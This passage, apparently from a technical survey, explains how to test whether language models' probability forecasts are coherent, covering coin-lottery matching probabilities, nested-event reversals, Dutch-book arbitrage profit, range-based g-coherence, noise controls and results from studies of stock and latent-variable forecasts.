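| Deadline | A bridge reopens by 31 December | It reopens by 30 June | Wording that suggests "between July and December" |
| Conjunction | Rain in Boston | Rain in Boston and in New York | Wording that suggests "only in Boston" |
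| Partition | At least 1 mm | At least 1 mm but less than 10 mm | Gaps or overlaps at the boundaries |

Bets on deadlines should all pay on the same date, after the last deadline. If the June bet paid in July and the December bet paid in January, a model that imitates human impatience might choose the June bet because it pays sooner.

Conjunctions of unrelated events can produce strange questions. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of asking about SpaceX's value on the condition that Sri Lanka's rice production grows by 40%. They had a language model score 2,000 candidate combinations for relevance and kept the best 200 for each logical rule. They used another model call to reject sets in which the intended relation didn't hold, such as when a supposed negation was not the exact opposite of the original question.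 With only a dozen events, a person can check these relations by hand.

The wording of two nested bets should be enough to show that one implies the other, without relying on a fact the model may not have learned. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) compare a model's confidence on a two-step question with its confidence on the second step alone, after giving it the answer to the first. They count higher confidence on the two-step question as a violation of monotonicity. In an invented example, the two-step question is "Where was the director of this film born?" and the second step is "The director was Ana Ruiz. Where was she born?" A model could be 95% confident that someone else directed the film, very confident of that person's birthplace, and unsure of Ruiz's. Its higher confidence on the two-step question would then be coherent,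 even though it was mistaken about the director.

### Bets that combine an event with a coin

A *compound bet* adds a chance device to an event. For example, it might win only if at least 1 mm of rain falls and a fair coin lands heads. "Rain and heads" implies rain, so its matching probability should not exceed the one for rain. More precisely, it should be half as large, so if the matching probability for rain is 0.43, the one for rain and heads should be 0.215. Ordinary nested events have no such fixed ratio, since logic does not determine what share of rainy days have at least 10 mm.

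The halving rule needs more assumptions than monotonicity does. If a model is indifferent between the rain bet and a coin lottery with winning probability m, we can put the same extra coin flip before both, so that tails wins nothing and heads leads to the original bet or lottery. To remain indifferent, the model must satisfy the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) explains as the rule that a preference between two lotteries depends only on how they differ. The model must also treat heads followed by a lottery with chance m as a single lottery with chance m/2, which economists call the *reduction of compound lotteries*. Finally, it must think the rain and the coin are independent.

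People often fail to reduce compound lotteries, and combining a coin with an event of unknown probability may be harder still. *Randomize at your own Risk* describes it as an open question how people treat such combinations and whether it matters which part they learn about first. Andrews cites a 2026 study by Tak and colleagues that found widespread violations of the expected utility axioms, including independence, in language models, though models that reasoned for longer did substantially better.

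An ambiguity attitude can break the halving rule too. In the linear model from the previous section, with τ = 0.05 and σ = 0.8, an event with a probability of 0.6 has a matching probability of 0.53. If the agent treats "rain and heads" as one uncertain event with a probability of 0.3, its matching probability is 0.29 instead of the 0.265 given by the halving rule.

The halving rule is therefore better as a check on how a model handles two-stage bets than as a test of its beliefs about rain. A useful control is a bet that a die shows 1 or 2 and a coin lands heads, which wins with probability 1/6. If the model gets the die bet right but the rain bet wrong, poor arithmetic is unlikely to be the cause. The tester should describe the coin flip before the event in half the queries and after it in the other half.

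### Choosing the narrower event

Suppose a bridge is closed for repairs. Event A is that it reopens by 30 June and event B is that it reopens by 31 December, so A implies B. A tester asks a model for both probabilities, then asks it to choose between bets on each event and coin lotteries, all with the same prize. The results are invented.

| Event | Stated probability | Model chooses the event over a lottery of | Model chooses a lottery over the event at |
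|---|---|---|---|
| A: reopens by 30 June | 10% | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| B: reopens by 31 December | 25% | 0.10 | 0.13 |

The stated probabilities are coherent. The lottery choices put the matching probability for A between 0.14 and 0.17 and the one for B between 0.10 and 0.13, so the narrower event comes out higher. Writing ≻ for "is chosen over", and assuming that the model prefers a better chance of winning to a worse one, the contradictory choices are

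bet on A ≻ 0.14 lottery ≻ 0.13 lottery ≻ bet on B.

This ranks A above B, although B wins whenever A does. A trader could exploit this. If the model holds the bet on B, it will swap it for the 0.13 lottery, and then swap that lottery for the bet on A. Both swaps follow its own preferences, but it no longer wins the prize if the bridge reopens between July and December, and it has received nothing in exchange.

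As the linear model showed, an ambiguity attitude can stop the matching probabilities of coherent beliefs from adding up, but it can't reverse their order. Any increasing function f that turns probabilities into matching probabilities preserves that order.

The same is true in theories of ambiguity that don't start from a probability. Choquet expected utility gives each event a weight, and the set of weights is called a *capacity*. The weights don't have to be additive, but *Common Belief in Choquet Rationality and Ambiguity Attitudes* (2019) defines a capacity as monotone, which means an event can't have more weight than an event it implies. For one version of the theory, *Choquet rank-dependent utility with an exogenous unambiguous source* (2025) proves that an agent's matching probabilities are exactly its capacity. Such an agent's matching probability for June will therefore never be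 higher than the one for December.

The argument about f assumes that the same increasing function applies to both events. If the matching probability were 0.08 + 0.75P for A and 0.46P for B, coherent beliefs of 10% for A and 25% for B would produce matching probabilities of 0.155 and 0.115, the midpoints of the two ranges in the example. Different functions might be plausible if one description were much more familiar or vivid than the other, but it's hard to see why they would apply to two deadlines for the same bridge.

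The tester can look for the cause of the reversal by offering the model a direct choice between A and B. If it chooses B, its choices form a cycle, and the comparisons with the coins are probably causing the reversal. If it chooses A, the coins are not the cause, and the model may have misunderstood one of the events.

#### Misread events

In *Failures of Contingent Thinking*, Piermont and Zuazo-Garin (2026) discuss this kind of misunderstanding using an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. After reading about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice, most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. They might have taken "bank teller" to mean "bank teller but not a feminist", which would make the two statements mutually exclusive. A model could similarly take "reopens by 31 December"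 to mean "reopens between July and December", and then its choices about the bridge would be coherent.

Piermont and Zuazo-Garin's test uses bets with more than one winning condition. A person who sees that A implies B gains nothing from adding A to a bet that already wins on B. In the bridge example, A is reopening by 30 June and B is reopening by 31 December. The tester can find the model's matching probability for a bet that wins "if the bridge reopens by 31 December, or if it reopens by 30 June". If the model understands the events, this probability should be about the same as for B alone. If the model reads B as July to December, the probability should rise from about 0.115 to 0.115 + 0.155 = 0.27, assuming the model has no ambiguity attitude.

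Comparing matching probabilities is safer here than asking the model to choose between B and "A or B". The two bets are identical, and *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that some models, including Gemma 4, are severely biased toward a position or label when choosing between identical options.

People can also misread a conjunction by taking "and" to mean "either". Someone who reads "bank teller and feminist" this way thinks that being a bank teller is enough to win. Adding "bank teller" as another way to win would therefore not make the bet more attractive to them, though it would to someone who reads "and" correctly.

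#### Reversals caused by noise

Even an agent that understands both events can rank their probabilities in the wrong order because of random errors. In *The Distribution and Relevance of Ambiguity Attitudes*, von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann (2025) asked 2,177 Dutch adults to choose between bets on the Amsterdam stock index and bets on a wheel of fortune, for a real prize of €20. Three or four choices per event located each matching probability within a range between 0.01 and 0.1 wide. The researchers counted a violation only when the whole range for the narrower event lay above the range for the wider one. They found violations in 14% of the comparisons between nested events, and 55% of participants committed at least one in a typical survey wave.

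Von Gaudecker and colleagues attribute these reversals to decision errors. Consistent with this, reversals were less common when the estimated frequencies of the two events were further apart. Participants estimated that an index fund had ended 69% of six-month periods at or below 110% of its starting value. They estimated 47% for a narrower event inside this one, a value between 95% and 110%, and reversed the order in 24% of cases. For another narrower event, a value below 95%, they estimated 22% and reversed the order in only 10% of cases.

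Their model adds a normally distributed error to each matching probability. If both errors are independent and have standard deviation σ, the chance that the narrower event comes out higher is

Φ(−gap / (σ√2)),

where gap is the difference between the error-free matching probabilities and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The median σ in the study was 0.076. At that value, a gap of 0.1 produces a reversal about 18% of the time and a gap of 0.3 only about 0.3% of the time, if we ignore the width of the ranges. Reversals are therefore more informative when the wider event is clearly more probable than the narrower one.

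### Dutch books and the arbitrage profit

Probabilities can conflict in many ways besides reversals. To catch all of them, we can treat a model's probabilities as prices at which a bettor can buy or sell bets. A bet on an event with probability p and stake b costs b·p and pays b if the event happens. Selling the bet amounts to buying it with a negative stake. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that the bettor can construct a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a profit whatever happens, if and only if the probabilities are incoherent.

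Checking simple rules one at a time can miss a conflict. Suppose three events are mutually exclusive and a model gives each a probability of 40%. Every pair passes, because 40% and 40% add up to less than 100%, but all three add up to 120%. A bettor who sells the model one third of a unit of each bet collects 0.4 and pays out at most one third, for a guaranteed profit of at least 0.067. A search over all possible bets would find this Dutch book. As Andrews points out, a model that passes such a search can't fail any other test of coherence on the same answers.

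The search needs a table, called the *incidence matrix* M, with one row for each event and one column for each atom. The entry M_ij is 1 if atom j belongs to event i and 0 otherwise. Here is M for the three conflicting answers about a stock return, z, from Andrews and Sarkar in the opening section.

| Event | Stated probability | Atom 1: −1 ≤ z < 0 | Atom 2: 0 ≤ z < 1 | Atom 3: any other return |
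|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 ≤ z < 0 | 0.4000 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 ≤ z < 1 | 0.3833 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 ≤ z < 1 | 0.8167 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If atom j happens, a bet with stake b_i on event i earns b_i(M_ij − p_i). The *arbitrage profit* is the largest amount t that the bettor can guarantee:

maximise t subject to Σ_i b_i(M_ij − p_i) ≥ t for every atom j, and Σ_i |b_i| ≤ 1.

The last condition limits the total stake to one unit. Writing each stake as an amount bought minus an amount sold removes the absolute values and makes the problem a linear programme, which standard software can solve.

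In the example, the best plan is to buy one third of a unit of each narrow range and sell one third of a unit of the wide range. The purchases cost (0.4000 + 0.3833)/3 = 0.2611 and the sale brings in 0.8167/3 = 0.2722. If the return falls in either narrow range, the bettor receives one third of a unit and pays out the same amount. If it falls elsewhere, no money changes hands. The profit is therefore 0.0334/3 ≈ 0.0111 in either case.

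#### Distance from the nearest coherent set

The arbitrage profit also measures how much the model would have to change its answers to make them coherent. Raising the narrow ranges to 0.4111 and 0.3944 and lowering the wide one to 0.8056 removes the conflict, apart from rounding, and moves no answer by more than 0.0111. Smaller changes wouldn't be enough, because the three together have to close a gap of 0.0334, so at least one must cover a third of the gap or more.

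This is true in general. If π is a probability distribution over the atoms, the coherent probability of event i is (Mπ)_i = Σ_j M_ij π_j, and

arbitrage profit = min over π of max over i of |(Mπ)_i − p_i|.

For one half of the proof, suppose that some coherent set lies within a distance d of the model's answers. If the atoms really had the probabilities behind that set, each bet would earn at most d per unit of stake on average, so no bettor can guarantee more than d. For the other half, Andrews and Sarkar use the minimax theorem to reverse the order of the problem, so that the distribution π is chosen first and the bettor responds to it. The bettor's best response is to put the whole stake on the event with the largest gap between (Mπ)_i and p_i, which yields a profit equal to that gap.

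Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, describe the coherent answers geometrically. Each column of M lists the answers of a forecaster who is certain of one atom, and every coherent set of answers is a weighted average of the columns. With the events "warm", "rainy" and "warm and rainy", the columns are (1, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0), which form the corners of a tetrahedron. Its four faces correspond to the four conditions for coherence. P(warm and rainy) can't be negative or exceed P(warm) or P(rainy), and it must be at least P(warm) + P(rainy) − 1.

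The distance formula also bounds the incoherence that rounding can create. Rounding coherent answers to the nearest percentage point moves each by at most 0.005, so it can't create a profit above 0.005. Rounding to the nearest five percentage points can create a profit of up to 0.025.

#### Other ways to measure incoherence

Without a limit on the stakes, any Dutch book could earn an unlimited amount. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) therefore treats Dutch books as a yes/no test. Limiting the stakes makes it possible to measure the size of the incoherence, but the result depends on the limit chosen. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) cites a proof by De Bona and Finger that if each bet has its own limit, the largest guaranteed profit equals the total change needed to make the answers coherent, weighted by those limits. With one unit allowed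 on each event, the largest guaranteed profit in the stock example is 0.0334 instead of 0.0111.

With a limit on the total stake, a bettor can profit no more from two unrelated conflicts of the same size than from one, because the same stake has to be split between them. With separate limits, the two profits add up. Profit under a total limit therefore measures the worst conflict in a set, while profit under separate limits measures the overall amount of conflict.

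Both measures give a 5-point error the same weight wherever it occurs. Paleka and colleagues prefer a logarithmic measure, which is more sensitive near 0 and 1. If p is the probability given to an event and q the one given to its complement, their measure is

V = −2 log[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)].

Answers of 0.5 and 0.6 sum to 1.1, and answers of 0.89 and 0.01 sum to 0.9, so both pairs are off by 0.1. The arbitrage profit is 0.05 for both, but the logarithmic measure V is about 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second. This makes V attractive for stated probabilities of rare events, where the difference between 1% and 11% matters a lot. It is less suitable for coin lotteries, which are often least precise near 0 and 1.

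### Coherence tests for ranges

Coin-lottery choices give a range for each matching probability instead of an exact number. *From imprecise probability assessments to conditional probabilities with quasi additive classes* (2012) uses a condition called *g-coherence* for such ranges. A set of ranges is g-coherent if at least one coherent set of probabilities can be formed by taking one probability from each range.

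The linear programme needs only a small change. If the range for event i runs from l_i to u_i, the tester looks for the smallest d for which some distribution π satisfies

l_i − d ≤ (Mπ)_i ≤ u_i + d for every event i.

If d is zero, the ranges are g-coherent. Otherwise, d is the smallest arbitrage profit consistent with the choices. For the bridge, the closest coherent answer gives both events a probability of 0.135. This is 0.005 below the range for A and 0.005 above the range for B, so d = 0.005.

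Replacing each range with its midpoint can create false violations. Suppose the ranges for two exclusive events are 0.20–0.25 and 0.30–0.35, and the range for their union is 0.50–0.53. The midpoints for the two events add up to 0.55, more than the union's midpoint of 0.515. But probabilities of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50 fit all three ranges, so the choices don't show incoherence.

The range test is lenient because wide ranges are easy to satisfy. Direct questions give exact numbers, so they would look more incoherent than lotteries even if both methods measured the same beliefs. To make the comparison fair, the tester can work out which lotteries a player with the stated probability would have chosen. A player who states 0.25 would prefer the bet to any lottery with a lower chance of winning, and prefer any lottery with a higher chance to the bet. If the lotteries include 0.24 and 0.27 but nothing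 in between, the stated 0.25 becomes the range 0.24 to 0.27, and the tester can apply the same programme to both methods.

Two values of d are worth reporting for matching probabilities. The first comes from the full programme, which includes additivity, a condition that matching probabilities can violate because of an ambiguity attitude. The second comes from a version that requires only monotonicity across the nested pairs. This second d is half the largest amount by which the bottom of a narrower event's range exceeds the top of a wider event's range. In the bridge example both versions give 0.005, so additivity doesn't affect the result.

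A range can also reflect indecision. *Eliciting ambiguity with mixing bets* (2019) mentions a 1961 proposal by Smith to treat the whole interval of odds at which an agent is willing to bet as its probability. G-coherence may be too weak for ranges that reflect indecision. Suppose that B wins whenever A does, and that the range is 0.12–0.15 for A and 0.10–0.20 for B. The ranges pass because probabilities of 0.13 for A and 0.15 for B fit. If the lotteries were too far apart to locate B more precisely, nothing is wrong. But if the agent is undecided within each range, it would choose A over a 0.11 lottery and hesitate to choose B over the same lottery, even though B is at least as likely to win as A. *Convex Imprecise Previsions* makes the general point that avoiding a sure loss doesn't guarantee monotonicity when probabilities have lower and upper bounds. Adding lotteries between the existing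 ones helps to separate the two explanations, because the range will shrink only if it was caused by the spacing of the lotteries.

### Controls

The tester should again ask each question in a separate context. Asking about all the events in one session is a legitimate experiment, but it measures how well the model can make a list of answers consistent. Andrews and Sarkar found that asking in one session removed nearly all the incoherence in their main model.

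Repeating the questions lets us distinguish systematic incoherence from random variation. Suppose a model gives rain 62% and no rain 42% in one round, and 58% and 38% in the next. The arbitrage profit is 0.02 in each round, but the average answers are 60% and 40%, which are coherent. Averaging the profits from each round shows how incoherent the answers are for a user who asks each question once. Averaging the answers before calculating the profit shows whether they are consistently incoherent in the same direction. The second calculation is the right one to compare with a matching probability, because that is also estimated from many replies.

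Random variation in a model's answers will produce some incoherence, so the tester needs to estimate this *noise floor*. The simplest way is to ask about the same event twice. If a model gives rain a 60% chance in one session and 64% in another, a bettor can buy half a unit at 0.60 and sell half a unit at 0.64 for a profit of 0.02. A conflict between answers about two different events is notable only if it allows a larger profit than this. For a whole set of events, the tester can take the coherent probabilities nearest to the model's answers, add random errors as large as those between repeated answers, and calculate the arbitrage profit, repeating this a few thousand times with new errors. To count as more than noise, the profit from the model's real answers should exceed nearly all of the simulated profits.

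Lotteries need a separate noise floor, which the tester measures by running the entire matching procedure twice for the same event and counting how often the first range lies completely above the second. If this happens in 8% of cases, noise alone should put the range for a narrower event completely above the range for a wider one in no more than about 8% of cases, and less often if their probabilities are far apart. A higher rate suggests that something other than noise is causing the reversals.

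It's also worth rewording the event in some of the repetitions. Different events necessarily have different descriptions, so a noise floor based on identical questions leaves out the effect of wording. This matters because, as Matta and colleagues explain, a violation doesn't reveal whether the model's beliefs are incoherent or the method measures them badly. If the answers barely change when the tester rephrases the question, bad measurement becomes a less likely explanation.

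A tester comparing methods or models should use the same events for each. Adding events to a set can never reduce the arbitrage profit, because the bettor can ignore the new ones. If direct questions cover 14 events and lotteries cover only six of them to save money, the tester should compare the two methods on those six.

Using equal numbers of events doesn't make a comparison of incoherence fair if the events are different, because some sets are more tightly connected than others. Andrews and Sarkar showed this with sets of eight events about two stocks. Each set contained the four ranges for the first stock and four combinations of ranges for both. In the *linked* sets, the four combinations covered every way a single range for the first stock could occur, so their probabilities had to add up to the probability of that range. In the *dispersed* sets, each combination involved a different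 range for the first stock, and no such equation applied. The linked sets were more incoherent on average, even though the model answered the same number of questions for both.

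## How incoherent directly stated probabilities are

Some of the early evidence comes from models that are now several generations old. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events. Half concerned the weather in England on a random day in 2025, and half concerned political and social changes by 2025. For a pair such as "rainy" and "cold", the models gave separate probabilities for each event and for combinations such as "rainy or cold". Zhu and Griffiths then added and subtracted the answers to form *probabilistic identities*, sums that equal zero for any coherent forecaster. Two of them are

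P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0,

P(A) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B) = 0.

The first identity has as many plus terms as minus terms, and the second has one more plus term. When people answer such questions, balanced identities average about zero, those with one extra plus term average above zero, and those with two extra average about twice as high. All four models showed the same pattern, though larger models deviated less than smaller ones.

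Zhu and Griffiths explain this with a theory of human judgment called the *Bayesian Sampler*. The forecaster imagines N cases and counts how many include the event, then adds β cases in which it happens and β in which it doesn't. If the underlying probability is θ, the average answer is

(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β).

With N = 8 and β = 1, this is 0.8θ + 0.1, which pulls every answer toward 50%. The θ terms cancel in both identities. The constants also cancel in the first, but in the second they leave 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.1.

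These average answers would still pass two simple tests. A narrower event never gets a higher average than a wider one, because the averages rise with θ, and the averages for an event and its complement add up to 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. The formula also has the same form as the linear model of ambiguity attitudes, with τ = 0.1 and σ = 0.8. If this forecaster's matching probabilities followed its answers, a tester would measure an insensitivity index of 0.2 even though the forecaster had no ambiguity attitude. Calculating the same index from stated probabilities would show whether they were already compressed.

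The pattern is better established than the explanation, because a rival theory, in which random errors corrupt the count, predicts the same deviations. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that they can't tell from the models' answers which theory is right.

Some models violate even the complement rule, which requires the probabilities of an event and its complement to sum to 1. In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) asked Gemma-2-9b, a small open model, for the probabilities of 1,728 dice events, such as a total above 15 from eight rolls of a ten-sided die, and separately for the probability of each event's complement. The sum of the two answers differed from 1 by 0.13 on average, though some of that gap may be random variation.

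Dividing both answers by their sum nearly eliminated the gap, but slightly raised their mean squared distance from the true probabilities, from 0.060 to 0.065. Joyce's theorem guarantees that some coherent pair scores better than an incoherent one, but dividing by the sum may not produce it. Suppose a model gives an event 90% and its complement 30%. If the event happens, the total squared error is 0.10. Dividing by the sum gives 75% and 25%, which raises the error to 0.125. Subtracting half the excess from each answer gives 80% and 20%, which lowers it to 0.08. Subtraction also lowers the error if the event doesn't happen.

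Paleka and colleagues test forecasts one rule at a time and count a check as failed when their logarithmic measure, V, is at least 0.01. For the complement rule, answers of 50% and 60% only just fail, and so do answers of 1% and 96%. A pair of answers can therefore pass when its sum is off from 100% by nearly 10 points in the middle of the scale, but by only about 3 points near the ends.

### Fourteen questions about a stock

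Andrews and Sarkar search for every possible conflict at once. They drew 50 trading dates between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each date, for a total of 100 "stock-days". For each stock-day, they gave a model the stock's previous 60 daily returns, with dates but without the company's name, and asked for the probability, to four decimal places, that the next day's return would fall in one of four ranges or in a combination of them. They asked about each of the 14 resulting events in a separate session.

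GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was the most coherent of the 15 models, with an average arbitrage profit of 0.0021. The profit is also the distance to the nearest coherent set of answers, so on a typical stock-day the model's answers could become coherent without any of them moving by more than about 0.2 percentage points. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with an average profit of 0.1994, so on average at least one of its answers would have to move by about 20 points. Rounding to four decimals can create a profit of at most 0.00005, which is far too small to explain even GPT-OSS-120B's average.

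Some of GPT-OSS-120B's conflicts were larger than its average. Its profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days, at least 0.005 on 15 and at least 0.01 on six.

The models differed much less in accuracy. Their Brier scores ranged only from 0.1966 to 0.2157, while their arbitrage profits differed by a factor of about 100. Part of this contrast arises because the arbitrage profit depends on the worst conflict in a set, whereas the Brier score averages squared errors over all the events. Moving one answer 20 percentage points away from the true probability adds 0.2² = 0.04 to that event's expected score, but only about 0.003 to the average over 14 events. Brier scores also have little room to improve when nobody can predict the next day's return well. A forecaster who correctly assumed that returns followed a normal distribution would expect a Brier score of about 0.205 on these 14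 events.

Coherence was nevertheless better for telling the models apart. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed significantly in profit and only 32 in Brier score. A Brier score depends on how the stocks happened to move, which adds noise that a coherence test avoids.

The two rankings agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.91, and Andrews and Sarkar note that Paleka and colleagues also found more coherent models to be more accurate. General ability could improve both coherence and accuracy, so this doesn't show that making a model more coherent would make it more accurate. Memory could also improve both, because some of the models may have seen these returns in training, and a model that remembered every outcome would be perfectly accurate and coherent. Hiding the company names makes it less likely that the models relied on memory.

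#### More connections between events

Andrews and Sarkar also showed GPT-OSS-120B the histories of two stocks and asked about 16 joint events, such as both stocks falling sharply on the same day. Adding these to the separate events for each stock raised the average profit by 0.0024. Showing the model the second stock's history made its answers about the first stock less coherent, even with the joint events left out of the calculation.

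Comparing linked and dispersed sets is a cleaner test because the number of events stays the same. The linked sets had higher average profits than the dispersed sets, by 0.0010 for two stocks and 0.0021 for two days. These differences are small in absolute terms but large relative to GPT-OSS-120B's baseline of 0.0021.

The method also finds conflicts between forecasts that nobody can score yet because their outcomes are years away. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about a single trading day two, five or ten years ahead, the profit was between 0.0070 and 0.0080, more than three times the baseline.

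#### A possible counting error

Some of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence may come from miscounting, as in the stock example in the opening section. The prompt listed 60 past returns, and the model's answers for the two adjacent ranges and the combined range equal 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60. The model seems to have counted the past days in each range and used their share of the total as its forecast. If so, it miscounted at least once, because 24 and 23 add up to 47, not 49.

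That would be a slip in arithmetic across separate sessions rather than conflicting beliefs about the stock. Two other results fit this explanation. Adding the correct frequencies to the prompt reduced incoherence, and 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical in all five repetitions, as we might expect if it usually performed the same calculation. Averaging the repetitions therefore helped only a little.

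However, telling the model to count the returns and then adjust the count using its judgment made its answers much more incoherent. Perhaps the instruction created more opportunities for error, or the adjustments differed between sessions. The example is also a single case, which Andrews and Sarkar chose because it was unusually incoherent, so it can't show how common miscounts are.

#### Irrelevant remarks

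A short personal note in the prompt could increase incoherence by an order of magnitude. Andrews and Sarkar tried seven notes, and most produced statistically significant increases. The largest came from "my gut says the probability is around 70%" and from a remark that the user felt optimistic, though even a mention of that morning's coffee had an effect.

A small influence on each answer can produce a large conflict among them. Suppose mentioning 70% moves every answer one-tenth of the way toward 70%, so that p becomes 0.9p + 0.07. The answers for the four ranges should add up to 1, but now add up to 0.9 + 4 × 0.07 = 1.18. A bettor who sells a quarter of a unit of each range makes a guaranteed profit of 0.18/4 = 0.045, more than 20 times the baseline.

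Relevant information can also make forecasts less coherent. Naming the company increased incoherence slightly, and adding a news headline increased it a lot. A headline should change the forecasts, but the new forecasts should still be consistent with each other. Comparisons of elicitation methods must therefore use the same background information for each method. Otherwise, a sentence about a $100 prize might change the coherence of the answers even if choosing between bets had no effect.

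### One question at a time or all together

Asking GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in one session reduced the arbitrage profit to roughly what rounding would produce. Asking about an event and its complement together also reduced it. But when Andrews and Sarkar paired events that weren't nested or complementary, incoherence rose above the level for single questions. The benefit therefore seems to come from asking about the right related events together, not merely from asking more questions.

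Zhu and colleagues found that asking about a dice event and its complement in the same prompt improved both coherence and accuracy. But they also let the model reason in that version, whereas the separate questions asked for an intuitive judgment, so the improvement could have come from either change.

A user who needs several related probabilities should ask for them together. The resulting list is still little evidence of how well answers from different sessions agree. Suppose one session gives rain 60% and no rain 40%, and another gives 70% and 30%. Each list is coherent, but someone who takes the probability of rain from the first and of no rain from the second gets 60% and 30%, which add up to only 90%. Listing every possible outcome also becomes impractical, because the number of outcomes grows quickly with each extra day.

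A comparison of direct questions with coin lotteries should treat both methods alike. If the tester asks directly about all the events in one session but runs each lottery in a fresh one, the lottery estimates will probably look less coherent even if the bets themselves have no effect on coherence.

### Conflicts that survive rewording

The prompt in the stock experiment fully describes the event's possible outcomes, but many forecasts depend on an intermediate fact that the forecaster has to infer. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, October 2026 preprint) tests whether models handle such facts consistently. Its motivation is Scientist AI, a proposed safe AI system that would make predictions without pursuing goals and whose training would penalise inconsistent probabilities.

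In one of the test's invented cases, a newspaper called the Vigoum Gazette reports that a textile plant will not close. How much this matters depends on whether the Gazette is a careful source, which the model must infer from the records. The *law of total probability* connects the answers:

P(X) = Σ_z P(z) P(X | z),

where X is the plant's closure, z is the kind of source, and P(X | z) is the probability of closure if the source is of that kind. The correct probability that the Gazette is careful is 0.258. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if it is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall chance is

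0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate session. The *residual* is the log-odds of the model's direct answer for X minus the log-odds of the value implied by its other answers. If a model's direct answer were 35% and its other answers implied 30.7%, the residual would be about 0.20. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 corresponds to about 2.5 percentage points.

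#### Separating noise from incoherence

A residual might come from an unstable answer instead of a lasting conflict, so Potash asked some questions in three wordings. Let r_ik be the residual for question i in wording k, and r̄_i its average over the three wordings. The variance of the rewording noise is

σ² = average over i of the variance of r_i1, r_i2 and r_i3.

An average of three noisy residuals still contains noise with variance σ²/3, so the *persistent residual* subtracts it:

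persistent residual = √max(0, average of r̄_i² − σ²/3).

Suppose the residuals are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for one question and −0.3, −0.2 and −0.1 for another. The variance is 0.01 for each question, so noise adds about 0.01/3 ≈ 0.0033 to each squared mean. The average squared mean is 0.04, which makes the persistent residual √(0.04 − 0.0033) ≈ 0.19. No single correction would fix both questions, because their residuals have opposite signs. If the residuals were instead −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for both questions, the noise would be large but the persistent residual would be zero.

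The three wordings were very similar ("What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that"), so an error caused by another feature of the description would appear in all three and count as persistent.

| Model | Mean residual | Persistent residual (95% interval) | Rewording noise | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 0.16 | 400 |
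| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 0.34 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 0.30 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 0.51 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 0.50 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 0.64 | 1,100 |

The mean residual ignores signs and uses only the first wording of 90 problems, some of which test the law twice. The persistent residual and the noise come from 83 tests in three wordings. The persistent residual also gives extra weight to large conflicts, so it is higher than the mean residual for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was almost exactly coherent on most questions and far off on a few.

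GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent. Their direct answers differed from the implied values by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, respectively. According to Potash, GLM 5.3's conflicts mostly changed with the wording, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's mostly remained. This difference is plausible, but the two intervals overlap from 0.10 to 0.25, so the data don't establish it.

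Models that reasoned more weren't more coherent. Comparing models from different developers can't isolate the effect of reasoning, but Potash also compared the three wordings of each question within a model. The wording that led to more reasoning produced probabilities that were, on average, no more or less coherent than those from the other wordings.

#### Where the conflicts occurred

All seven models gave nearly coherent answers when a simple problem stated every number. In fault-diagnosis problems, verbal descriptions such as "usually" made answers only modestly less coherent. The largest residuals came from claims with several parts, supported by reports from sources whose reliability the prompt described only in words. For these claims, the mean residual reached 0.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

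Those claims are conjunctions, true only if every part is true. Claude Haiku 5.5 tended to give the whole claim a higher probability than its other answers implied, much as people overestimate conjunctions. Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to give it a lower one, so not all models share this bias.

Some conflicts arose because the model answered the wrong question. In one problem, a test lab had charged most of the batteries from the better production line at one speed, fast or slow, and most of those from the worse line at the other. The model had to estimate how likely a battery was to succeed if the lab *imposed* slow charging on it. DeepSeek V4-Pro answered 0.6735, the success rate of the batteries that the lab had chosen to charge slowly. The correct answer, which adjusts for the production line, was 0.605, and the model's other answers implied exactly that value.

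#### Incoherent answers and wrong answers

Within every model, larger residuals went with larger errors, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. Part of this link is unavoidable, because if the direct and implied answers are 1 unit of log-odds apart, at least one must be at least 0.5 units from the truth. Still, users can calculate the residual without an answer key, so they could apply it to real forecasts and treat those with large residuals as unreliable.

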